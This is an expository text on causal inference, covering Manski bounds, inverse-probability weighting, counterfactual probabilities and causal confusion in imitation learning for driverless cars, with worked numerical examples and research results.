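The experiment on the news website showed that a fake up-vote raised comments' final scores by 25 per cent on average. It could not show how the vote affected any particular comment, because each comment either got one or did not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe the outcome for the same unit both with and without a treatment, so the treatment's effect on that unit cannot be observed either.

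In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and takes a test at the end. Nobody will ever know what the same child would have scored after a year of the standard programme. According to the textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference*, at least half of the information needed for individual effects is always missing. The missing share grows with the number of treatments. If an app picks one of ten videos for each user, nine tenths of the potential outcomes are missing.

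Flicking a light switch shows the room both lit and dark, but at different moments. Using one result as the missing outcome for the other assumes that the room would respond the same way a moment later and that the first flick changed nothing else. The first assumption would be doubtful if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Holland calls relying on such assumptions the scientific solution, and it works well for laboratory equipment. *Causal Reasoning Book* describes a similar approach for a sick patient, Alice, in which the medicine is withheld from her identical twin and the twin's outcome is treated as Alice's missing one. The scientific solution is harder to apply to Ana, the user who saw a recommended video and came back the next day. The app could withhold the video from her next week, but she would already have seen it.

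Holland's other solution, the statistical one, uses data from different people to estimate an average effect instead of individual effects. Both solutions depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

### Why measuring the confounders is not enough

Suppose that heavy use of the app is the only confounder and that the log records it. Among heavy users, who sees the video is then random. If 80 per cent of those who see it return, compared with 60 per cent of those who do not, an analyst can correctly conclude that the video raises heavy users' return rate by 20 percentage points.

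Even though we know Ana is a heavy user, the log does not show whether she would have returned without the video, or how many people the video affected. As in a randomised trial, the same averages could come from a video that brings back 20 per cent of heavy users and drives nobody away, or from one that brings back 40 per cent and drives away 20 per cent.

Confounding is therefore a separate problem, because measuring the confounders can solve it without revealing anybody's missing outcome. When the confounders are hidden, the missing outcomes make even the average effect uncertain, by an amount that can be calculated.

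### The best and worst cases

Four different causal models could explain the log of 1,000 users, in which 400 of the 500 who saw the video returned, as did 100 of the 500 who did not. The log does not show whether the 500 non-viewers would have returned if they had seen the video, or whether the 500 viewers would have returned without it. Each missing outcome is either 1 (returned) or 0 (did not return), so an analyst can fill them in with all zeros and then with all ones.

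| | Returns in the log | Total if the missing outcomes are all 0 | Total if they are all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the video | 400 (from 500 viewers) | 400 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Nobody sees it | 100 (from 500 non-viewers) | 100 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |

The effect is smallest if the video would have brought back none of the non-viewers and all the viewers would have returned without it. This gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In the opposite case it is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. For any yes-or-no treatment and outcome, they are

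−[P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1)] ≤ effect ≤ P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0).

The distance between the two limits is the sum of all four probabilities in the table, which is always 1. Before seeing any data, an analyst knows only that the effect is between −1 and +1, so the log halves the range of possible effects, however many rows it has.

The interval always includes zero, because every user's missing outcome might be the same as the recorded one, in which case the video made no difference to anyone. So without further assumptions, passive data of this kind cannot even establish whether an average effect is positive or negative.

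### Assumptions that narrow the interval

If the video never puts anyone off returning, the effect cannot be negative, and the interval shrinks to between 0 and +0.8.

An analyst might also assume that viewers would be at least as likely to return as non-viewers if both groups saw the video, and also if neither did. The effect then cannot exceed the observed gap of 0.6, as the teaching notes *Manski Bounds* show. The assumption is plausible if the app chose viewers for their past engagement, but not if the company was using the video to win back people who had lost interest. Under both assumptions, the effect is between 0 and 0.6.

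A third possibility is to find an instrument, something that changes who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a coin toss had given half of the 1,000 users a version of the app with the video at the top of the screen.

| | Saw the video | Of these, returned | Did not see it | Of these, returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video at the top | 400 | 320 | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary version | 100 | 80 | 400 | 80 |

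The totals are the same as before. But because a coin toss divided the users, the return rate if everyone saw the video should be the same in both halves, apart from sampling error. In the first half, only 100 of the 500 outcomes needed to calculate this rate are missing, so it is between 320/500 and 420/500, or 64 and 84 per cent. By the same reasoning, the second half puts the return rate if nobody saw the video between 16 and 36 per cent. The effect is then between 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 and 0.84 − 0.16 = +0.68, so the analyst can be sure it is positive. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares Manski's bounds of this kind with others that James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil derived from stronger assumptions.

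If we assume there are no confounders, the interval shrinks to a single number, +0.6. Analysts usually report only that number, but the wider intervals show how much of the conclusion comes from the assumption.

### Weighting a log by known probabilities

Missing outcomes are much less of a problem when the analyst knows how likely each user was to get each treatment. Suppose an app chooses between two videos at random, with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of B. In 1,000 visits, it shows A 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and it shows B 100 times and gets 15 clicks. The company wants to know how many clicks it would have got if it had always shown B.

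Inverse-probability weighting divides each click by the probability of the choice that led to it. A click on B counts as 1/0.1 = 10 clicks, because each visitor who saw B stands in for ten visitors, nine of whom saw A. The 15 clicks on B become 150 in 1,000 visits, or 15 per cent, for always showing B. The same method gives 90/0.9 = 100 clicks, or 10 per cent, for always showing A.

In this case the plain click rates would have given the same answers. The weights make a difference when the probabilities vary between users. Suppose B is a cooking video and half of the visits come from people who like cooking. The app shows B to them with probability 0.16 and to everyone else with probability 0.04, for a total of 80 + 20 = 100 showings. If 14 of the 15 clicks came from the people who like cooking, the weighted total is

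14/0.16 + 1/0.04 = 87.5 + 25 = 112.5 clicks,

or 11.25 per cent. The plain rate of 15 per cent is too high because the app mostly showed B to people who were likely to enjoy it.

To evaluate any other way of choosing videos, the analyst divides the probability of each recorded choice under the new system by its probability under the old one. The analyst then multiplies each recorded outcome by this ratio and averages the results. The estimates can be noisy when some probabilities are small. In the cooking example, each click from the second group counts as 25, so one more click would have raised the estimate from 11.25 to 13.75 per cent.

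The method also needs overlap, which means the old system must have had some chance of making every choice that the new one would make. If the app had never shown B, there would be no clicks on B to weight, and the true click rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If it had shown B only to people who like cooking, the log would show their click rate, 17.5 per cent, but nothing for the other half of the visits. The rate for everyone could then be anywhere from 8.75 to 58.75 per cent. A recommender that always shows the video with the highest score has this problem with every user, because no other video has any chance of being shown at that moment. Engineers can guess B's click rate from those of similar videos, but the guess depends on the assumption that the videos are similar in the ways that affect clicks.

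Hospitals have the same difficulty when they update a diagnostic model after testing it in a trial, because no patient in the trial was treated with the new version's help. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, calculate bounds on the new model's effect in such cases. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have. So if the old model was wrong about a patient and the new one is right, the patient would have done at least as well with the new model as they did in the trial. The trial data can sometimes refute this assumption, for instance by showing that patients did better on average when a model was wrong about them, but cannot prove it.

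### Why Bing randomised its own decisions

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately created overlap. Bing scored each ad using the advertiser's bid and the predicted chance of a click. An ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in the mainline, a prominent part of the page. Otherwise it might appear in the sidebar. The engineers wanted to know what would happen if they changed the reserves.

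In ordinary logs, the apparent effect of one ad on another depended on how the pages were grouped. In one sample, users clicked on the second mainline ad on 7.5 per cent of pages when the top ad had a high predicted click rate and on 6.2 per cent when it had a low one, so a popular ad seemed to help the one below it. When Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate, a popular top ad went with fewer clicks on the second ad in both groups (4.8 against 5.1 per cent, and 15.6 against 18.1 per cent). The likely explanation is that people who are shopping click on more ads of every kind. The researchers warned that another, unknown confounder might reverse the result again.

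They also could not test new reserves by rerunning the old searches, because the log does not show whether users would have clicked on ads they never saw. Recorded traffic has the same limitation for testing a driverless car, since the other vehicles cannot react to it. Stored data does work for testing an image classifier, because a different guess does not change what is in the picture.

So for each page in the experiment, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number. The numbers averaged 1, and 95 per cent of them were between 0.52 and 1.74. After five weeks, the researchers had records of 22 million pages, which they could reweight to estimate the results of many different reserves. To test the method, they lowered the reserves by about 18 per cent on other traffic, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of mainline ads but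 had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

If a company instead tested each proposed change in a separate experiment, its engineers would have to build every version first, and each test typically takes a couple of months. The company can use one randomised log to answer many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when it collected the data, such as whether to use different reserves for different searches.

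The method worked only within the range covered by the random numbers, and the uncertainty grew sharply beyond it. A few pages with very large weights could also dominate an estimate. Bottou and colleagues left these pages out and assumed that the missing part could take any value between the lowest and highest possible, which is Manski's reasoning applied to a small part of the data. They could then tell whether more traffic would reduce the uncertainty or whether they needed to randomise more widely. The estimates also assume that users and advertisers do not change their behaviour in response to the new reserves, so they would not include the effect of people gradually learning to ignore the ads.

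### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Outsiders cannot randomise a company's decisions, but they can sometimes find events that have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues used such events in their study of Amazon, which found that at least 75 per cent of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them. The missing outcome is what a shopper who clicked on a recommendation would have done if the page had not shown it.

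The data covered September 2013 to May 2014 and came from people who had agreed to share their browsing through a Microsoft toolbar. Amazon's web addresses include a code for how a visitor reached a page, so the researchers could count direct visits and clicks on recommendations separately. They found 4,774 jumps in which a product's daily traffic reached at least five times its usual level. They kept the roughly 90 per cent in which direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30 per cent of the size of the jump. This excluded cases in which demand for both products rose together. For example, when the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, viewers may have looked for his older books too.

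In a made-up example, 100 people visit a product's page on an ordinary day and 12 click on a recommendation. One day 1,100 people visit and 42 click. The extra 1,000 visitors make 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3 per cent, close to the average in the study. If demand for the recommended products has not changed, the recommendations caused those extra clicks. At the same rate, they would cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, so at least 9, or 75 per cent, would have happened anyway.

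The jump in traffic is the instrument, so the estimate applies to people who visit during a jump and to products that have one. These products were more popular than average and included disproportionately many ebooks. Requiring steady demand also tended to select products whose recommendations few people wanted, which would lower the share of clicks that the recommendations appear to cause.

An experiment on a Latin American shopping site provides some support. It randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not, and the recommendations increased page views per user by 5 to 9 per cent. On Amazon, about 30 per cent of product views came through recommendations. If recommendations caused only a quarter of those views, they accounted for about 8 per cent of all product views. The agreement is encouraging, though the sites were different. *Split-door criterion*, a later paper by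 Sharma, Hofman and Watts, describes a more general method that does not require a sudden jump. The method uses a statistical test to check whether the supposed cause is independent of the part of the outcome that it cannot affect, such as direct visits.

### Would this patient have lived?

All these methods estimate averages. Questions about individuals are harder, and even experiments generally cannot settle them. In the invented drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. They could calculate this figure only because they had written down the complete model. No experiment could measure it directly, because nobody can go back and give the drug to patients who died without it.

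The statistician Philip Dawid objects to relying on counterfactual quantities because nobody can observe them or test the assumptions made about them, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions (Dawid, 2000, *Causal inference without counterfactuals*). In a reply, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) compared such objections to earlier "well-meaning crusades against threats from metaphysics". Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called the use of counterfactuals to choose treatments for individual patients "dangerously misguided" and defended ordinary statistical decision theory.

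Data can still rule out many values of a counterfactual even if they cannot reveal it exactly, and this is the best answer to Dawid. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest possible bounds and show that these bounds narrow when an analyst combines an experiment with passive records.

In the invented drug example, doctors treated 290 of every 1,000 patients in the hospital's records, and 215 of those treated survived. Of the 710 untreated patients, 227 survived and 483 died. From these records alone, the share of the 483 whom the drug would have saved could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. But a trial would show that 250 in 1,000 survive if everyone takes the drug. The 215 treated survivors are among those 250, so only 35 of the untreated patients would have survived with the drug. Even if all 35 were among the 483 who died, the drug would have saved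 at most 7.2 per cent of the 483. Separate trial results for patients with and without high blood pressure would narrow the range to between 1.5 and 3.8 per cent.

Passive records can reveal dangers that a trial missed. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) describes a hypothetical drug that appears to work equally well for men and women in a trial. A survey then records what happened to people who could choose whether to take it.

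| Survival rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial, without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survey, the 70% who chose the drug | 27% | 70% |
| Survey, the 30% who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

Men who chose the drug and survived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of all men. The trial shows that only 49 per cent of men survive with the drug, so the drug would kill every man who avoided it. Seventy per cent of the men who avoided it survived, and they make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of all men. The drug would therefore kill 21 per cent of all men, each of whom would live without it. Similar reasoning shows that it would save 49 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, and harm no women. Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers to give exact answers, and real data would usually give a range. The argument also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population,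 and that people respond to the drug the same way whether or not they chose it.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), a response to a later article by Mueller and Pearl, argues that an analyst can detect this kind of harm from the same data without counterfactuals, by looking at the effects of interventions. For example, giving the drug to the men who would avoid it lowers their survival rate from 70 per cent to zero, which is an average effect for that group. The rejoinder proves that the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment does harm. Dawid's side therefore has the stronger argument about how to choose treatments, though both approaches need the passive records as well as the trial.

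Counterfactuals are harder to avoid when a question is about a past event, as when a court must decide whether a drug caused a patient's death. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) discusses Ann, who chose to take an aspirin and recovered. Suppose an experiment shows that 12 per cent of people recover without aspirin, and passive records show that 12 per cent of people both avoid aspirin and recover. Everyone who would recover without aspirin is then among those who avoided it. Ann took it, so the aspirin must have caused her recovery.

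The answer for Ana is less certain. Suppose the company ran an experiment and found that 25 per cent of users return if nobody sees the video, or 250 of the 1,000. In the log, 100 non-viewers returned, so the other 150 must be among the 500 viewers. Only 100 viewers failed to return, so at least 50 of those 150 are viewers who did return. Between 50 and 150 of the 400 viewers who returned would therefore have come back without the video, and the probability that Ana, one of the 400, would have done so is between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent. If the video never drives anyone away, the probability is exactly 37.5 per cent, but neither the log nor the experiment can show whether Ana is one of those 150 users.

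## Driverless cars that learn from recorded driving

Many driverless-car systems learn from recordings of human drivers. Engineers train a neural network to predict what the drivers did, and then let the network drive. The recordings are passive data, because the engineers did not decide when each driver braked or turned. A hidden confounder may have influenced the driver, such as a horn that no sensor recorded. The network's steering creates feedback, because it changes what the cameras see next. The recordings also lack counterfactuals, such as how the lorry behind would have responded if the driver had pulled out sooner.

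### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict an expert's recorded action from the recorded observations. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives a small example in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulator's autopilot acted as the expert and drove for about 3.3 hours. Twenty times a second, the computer saved a camera image, a lidar scan (a map of distances measured by laser), the car's speed and the position of the lane ahead, along with the autopilot's throttle, brake and steering. Training then adjusted a neural network until its predicted controls were close to the recorded ones. On moments held back from training, its predicted steering differed from the autopilot's by an average of 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1.

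The network then takes over the controls, the simulator moves the car, and the camera produces the next image from the new position. During training, a wrong prediction had no effect on the next image, because the autopilot had already driven the route. Now one can move the car somewhere the autopilot never went, and the network has no examples of how to get back.

Suppose a network makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 decisions. A one-minute drive takes 1,200 decisions, so most drives have no mistakes. If the network corrected each mistake at its next decision, the car would spend an average of well under a hundredth of a second off course per drive. If it never recovered, the average would be about 3.5 seconds. In a two-minute drive, that average would rise to about 13 seconds, nearly four times as long, because the network would have twice as many chances to go wrong and more time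 would remain after each mistake. The error rate on held-out recordings is the same in all these cases.

This can happen but is not certain to. Kieto's network drove for hours without a collision, including on routes not in its training data. But it was alone on the road, so it never had to react to anyone else.

### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described a less obvious failure. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, which show the windscreen and a dashboard with a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. For the second network, the dashboard is covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

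Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian during 60 of them in a row. Each frame shows the scene just before the driver's next action, so the light is still off in the first of the 60 frames and still on in the frame after the last. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's action correctly in the other 998 frames. It would do equally well on held-out recordings of similar drives. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes, the light never comes on, and the car hits the first pedestrian it meets.

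The pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is still there and keeps the driver braking now, so the light and the current braking have a common cause. The confounder is not hidden here, because the camera can see the pedestrian. A rule based on the pedestrian would fit the recordings perfectly, but a light in a fixed position is probably much easier for a network to detect than a person who might be anywhere in the image.

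The network needs data on how the driver would respond to an intervention on the scene. The driver would brake if somebody put a pedestrian in the road, but not if somebody switched the light on by hand. The recordings contain hardly any frames that show a pedestrian with the light off, or the light on with no pedestrian, and these few barely affect the network's average error.

### More information, worse driving

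Covering the dashboard is easy, but other clues to the driver's last action are harder to remove, such as the car's recent path. The path seems useful for driving, but it also reveals whether the driver was already braking or turning. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's past path.

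| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's driving better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The spread in collision counts was almost as large as the averages, so the difference in distance is perhaps more convincing. These results also don't prove that the network was copying its own past actions, because a network with more inputs might fail for other reasons.

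The researchers' own experiments give clearer evidence. They printed a small number on the screen of Atari video games to show the player's previous action. The number had no effect on the game, and the screen was otherwise unchanged. In Pong, a network trained with the number on screen predicted the player's actions in held-out recordings more accurately than one trained without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

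Cars trained on recorded driving sometimes stop and never start again. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) call this the inertia problem in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. In recordings, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so a network can predict well by staying stopped whenever the car is stopped. After stopping at a red light, the car may stay there when the light turns green.

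These results are old for this field, but the problem has continued. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent planner, Diffusion Planner, whose driving score fell by nearly 10 percentage points when it received more data about the car's own motion. Speed and acceleration are relevant to driving, so leaving them out is a crude solution.

### Choosing among causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues proposed keeping all the inputs and working out which ones cause the expert driver's actions. With two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, the driver may respond to both, only the pedestrian, only the light, or neither. Each of these four possibilities is a candidate causal graph.

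The researchers trained one network to cover all the candidates. At each training step, the program blanks out a random selection of inputs and tells the network which ones are missing. The trained network can then act as any of four drivers, depending on which inputs are switched on. All the versions that use the light will predict the recordings well, so choosing between them requires information from outside the recordings. The researchers tried two ways of getting it.

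One method was to let the versions act. The program runs a version, records its total reward as a score, and repeats this with others. The version that uses only the light would soon score badly. An image can have dozens of inputs, and 30 inputs give more than a billion possible combinations, too many to try them all. The program therefore assumes that each input adds to or subtracts from the score separately, estimates these contributions by regression, and concentrates on the promising combinations.

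In the other method, the program collects the situations in which the versions disagree most, and the expert says what they would do in each. A frame with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off would be a very informative one to ask about.

In two simple control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a simulated robot hop, both methods found the correct causes. When the versions acted, a few tens of attempts brought the score close to that of a network that had never seen the misleading input. Asking the expert closed only part of the gap, but it took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert keeps labelling the situations the learner gets into. To do as well, DAgger needed hundreds of questions on the hill task and tens of thousands on the robot task. In three Atari games, letting the versions act improved every score and recovered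 the whole loss in two games, but asking the expert did not work.

The researchers did not test the remedy on driving. It requires a way to split an image into factors, such as "pedestrian" and "light", and it worked less well when they deliberately mixed the factors. Trying out the versions on a real road would also be dangerous, because it would mean letting the light-only version drive towards a pedestrian.

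Samsami and colleagues tried to identify the causes of the car's speed from the recordings alone. They reduced each scene to 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict speed. In CARLA, this cut failures from inertia by more than 75 per cent and collisions by more than 30 per cent. This method finds the true causes only if the 128 variables include everything that influences speed. That is a strong assumption, because human drivers can also use sounds and knowledge that cameras do not record.

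### What the sensors missed

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first published 2020) starts from recordings that drones make above motorways. A drone can measure each car's position and speed, but it cannot capture the tail lights. A driver who brakes because the car in front has its brake lights on will seem, in the data, to have braked for no reason.

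In the toy model, the right action depends on the tail light, which is on half the time regardless of anything the drone records. The human driver always acts correctly and scores 1. The clone correctly learns that drivers in any given position accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random half the time. It is right half the time and scores 0.5. More drone footage would not raise its score, because the footage does not show the tail light.

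The researchers then worked out that ordinary behavioural cloning can match the expert if the clone receives everything that the driver's action depended on, and no hidden factor affects both the action and anything else that matters. It can also work when the clone sees less than the driver. Suppose some drivers slow down slightly when a favourite song comes on, and the song has no other connection with how the drive turns out. A clone that cannot hear the radio will slow down equally often but at random moments, and the results will be the same on average.

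Under a version of the adjustment rule, the clone needs a set of recorded inputs that blocks every non-causal connection between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, the clone should copy how often the driver takes each action given those inputs. If it doesn't, the clone does worse than the driver in some world consistent with the causal graph and the recordings. The tail light example fails this test because the light affects both the driver's choice and whether that choice is safe.

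Using every available input can therefore be a mistake, even when none of them is an effect of the driver's last action. In one experiment, researchers added the braking of a car in the left-hand lane to a simulated motorway. The hidden tail light influenced both drivers, and the weather, also hidden, influenced both the left-hand car's braking and the outcome. That braking is a collider, meaning a common effect of the tail light and the weather, so using it as an input connects the driver's action with the weather. A clone that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the human results almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0018 between the two distributions of outcomes. Adding the left-hand car's braking as an input raised the difference to 0.29.

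A clone can sometimes succeed even when no set of inputs meets the condition. Suppose that a driver's braking affects safety only by changing the gap to the car in front, that the drone records the gap, and that human drivers keep a safe gap 70 per cent of the time. If the analyst can establish from the data that braking would produce a safe gap 90 per cent of the time, and not braking 40 per cent, then a clone that brakes 60 per cent of the time will also keep a safe gap 70 per cent of the time (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70) and will be as safe as the humans overall. However, the analyst can determine those two causal effects from the recordings only by making further assumptions about the causal graph.

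### Horns, wind and eye movements

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, apply the same reasoning to sound. A driver hears car horns, but the recording has only images. In their example, the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side completely determine whether a horn sounds, so a clone with cameras on all sides can infer when the driver heard one and match the driver's perfect score. Without the side camera, no clone can score more than 0.5.

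They also extend the condition from one decision to a series. The analyst starts with the last decision and works backwards, assuming at each step that the clone will make all the later ones. Some early mistakes may then do no harm, such as picking the wrong lane two kilometres before an exit, if the clone later moves to the right one. But a series can be impossible to imitate even when each decision in it passes a standard test for confounding. *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (2022) used this kind of step-by-step blocking on real motorway recordings and imitated drivers significantly better than methods that ignored causation.

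Some confounders are hidden from the driver as well. A gust of wind can alter both the car's position and the recorded steering without the driver deciding anything. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate this noise from what the expert saw and the clone did not. Their method uses the situation some time earlier as an instrument. The car's position ten seconds ago helps to predict where it is now but, if gusts are short, is unrelated to the present gust. The method also estimates what the expert could see from the whole history. It requires the noise to fade within a known time and the recorded action to be the expert's intended action plus the noise. Even then, it narrows the gap between clone and expert but does not close it. Shao and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and a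 toy model of airline pricing, not on cars.

Another approach is to record more about the driver. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes while they drove in CARLA for 71 minutes in total. They then trained the network to give more weight to the parts of the image where the driver had looked. This method's improvement over ordinary behavioural cloning was 76 per cent larger than the next best method's. The car does not need an eye tracker after training.

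This should help with the dashboard light, as long as drivers rarely look at it. The method's theory assumes that drivers never look at irrelevant things, though the researchers accept that people do get distracted. Eye movements also cannot supply missing information. They may show that a driver suddenly looked over one shoulder, but if the driver was responding to a horn, the sound is still missing from the network's input.

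### Why recorded traffic cannot react

Even a recording from perfect sensors contains only what happened. Suppose a driver waits at the end of a slip road while a lorry passes at 25 metres a second. Engineers replay the recording to test a new driving model, and the model pulls out in front of the lorry. The recorded lorry keeps the same speed and hits the simulated car, but a real lorry driver might have braked or changed lanes. Replay can also make a model look safer than it is. If another car slowed down because the human driver was indicating, it will slow down in the replay even if the model never indicates.

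The recording shows the lorry's path after the human waited, but not the path it would have taken if the human had pulled out, which is the missing counterfactual. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) met a practical consequence of this in *Lao Siji* when they tried making their model stop where the human had stopped and wait for as long. This made no measurable difference to the model's score, partly because a car that sets off slightly late can be hit from behind by a replayed car that would have waited in reality.

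A replay is more reliable when the model stays close to the human's path. Canevaro and colleagues therefore train on replayed traffic but end each run if the model strays too far, because the other drivers would then have behaved differently than they did in the recording. Another solution replaces the recorded cars with simulated ones that follow simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Those cars can react, but their rules are the programmer's assumptions about how people drive.

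### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop testing compares a driving model's predictions with a fixed recording, while in closed-loop testing the model's own actions affect what it encounters next. Open-loop tests are much cheaper and need no simulator, but they cannot detect the failures described above. The brake-light rule is right 99.8 per cent of the time in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, it would fail the first time the car needed to brake for a pedestrian.

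The difference also matters for training. Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network in several ways on nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,500 hours of driving in four cities. One version used behavioural cloning. Another drove in a simulator, where it could practise recovering from its own mistakes, and received a reward at each moment for being close to the human driver's recorded position and speed. The scores below are out of 100.

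| Training method | Other cars replay the recording | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| Closed-loop training | 90.38 | 86.51 |

Both versions learned from human driving, without hand-written rules defining good driving. The gap between them is larger than the training method's general advantage, because this small network learns poorly through behavioural cloning. Flow Planner, the best earlier imitation-learning planner, scored 83.31 with reactive traffic. When the researchers applied their training method to adapted versions of three other planners, scores rose by 2 to 7 per cent.

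Closed-loop training helped even though the other cars in training only replayed their recordings. It could help because a simulator can calculate from physics where the car will go when it brakes or steers. The training therefore accounted for feedback between the car's actions and its own position, but not for how other drivers would react. Closed-loop training also seems to have reduced the confusion about causes. Data about the car's own motion improved the closed-loop planner, whereas such data harmed planners trained by open-loop imitation.

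Gao and colleagues found a sharper conflict between the two kinds of test. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to follow routes through reconstructions of real streets. In one experiment, they trained a model on human recordings for longer. Its predicted paths were the closest in its group to those of the human drivers, so an engineer who looked only at this measure, called displacement error, would have chosen it. But it also had the largest increase in failures that were the car's own fault, such as collisions and leaving the road, among the four variants that relied differently on the recordings without clearly changing the overall score.

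They also compared several models on an open-loop test, NAVSIM, and on two closed-loop tests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | NAVSIM (open loop) | AlpaSim (closed loop) | HUGSIM (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji (adapted openpilot) | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
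| Original openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

The AlpaSim column, which appears to reverse the ranking completely, is not a fair comparison because only Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in that simulator. HUGSIM is fairer because none of the models had trained there. DrivoR, the leader in the open-loop test, does badly in HUGSIM, while three models with quite different open-loop scores are level. However, WA-JEPA does well on both tests, and the original openpilot comes last on both. Open-loop scores seem to contain some information about driving ability, but too little to choose between good models.

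Training on human recordings raised openpilot's AlpaSim score from 0.377 to 0.766, and practice on its own mistakes then raised it to 0.907. For this practice, the researchers let the model drive, noted where it drifted from the route, and used a detailed map of the road to calculate how it should have steered back. Across 433 test scenes, failures from bad steering fell from 56 to 16, but front collisions stayed at about 15. The researchers could not use the map to calculate how a crossing car would respond, and they did not try to teach the model to brake or give way.

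Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the human recordings more directly. Drivers drift within their lanes for reasons that cameras cannot record, and a network trained to reproduce every drift may learn false causes. The researchers trained their model mainly to follow the centre of the lane and avoid the predicted paths of other vehicles, and used the human's path only where the lane gave no guidance. On Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, it did much better than an imitation-only version of the same model, but its success rate was still only 48.64 per cent.

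### A closed-loop test can measure the wrong thing

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports several faults in Bench2Drive itself. A driving model usually outputs a planned path, and a separate program, the controller, converts this into steering. The benchmark's standard controller sometimes steered towards the next point on the route instead of along the planned path. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames.

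The researchers turned this behaviour off and retested two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. The two had seemed about equally good in the original test, but UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A simple program that ignored all its sensors and drove towards the next route point at a constant speed scored 48.57.

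The test was supposed to set the driving model and observe the result, but the controller was driving some of the time. The test therefore measured the combined effect of UniAD and the controller, not the effect of UniAD alone. Correcting this requires only a check that the experiment applies the intended treatment.

The benchmark's comfort score was the share of one-second segments in each drive without sudden movements, so a stuck car got a perfect score for every second it stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97. Scoring comfort by distance driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

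### Simulators learned from recordings

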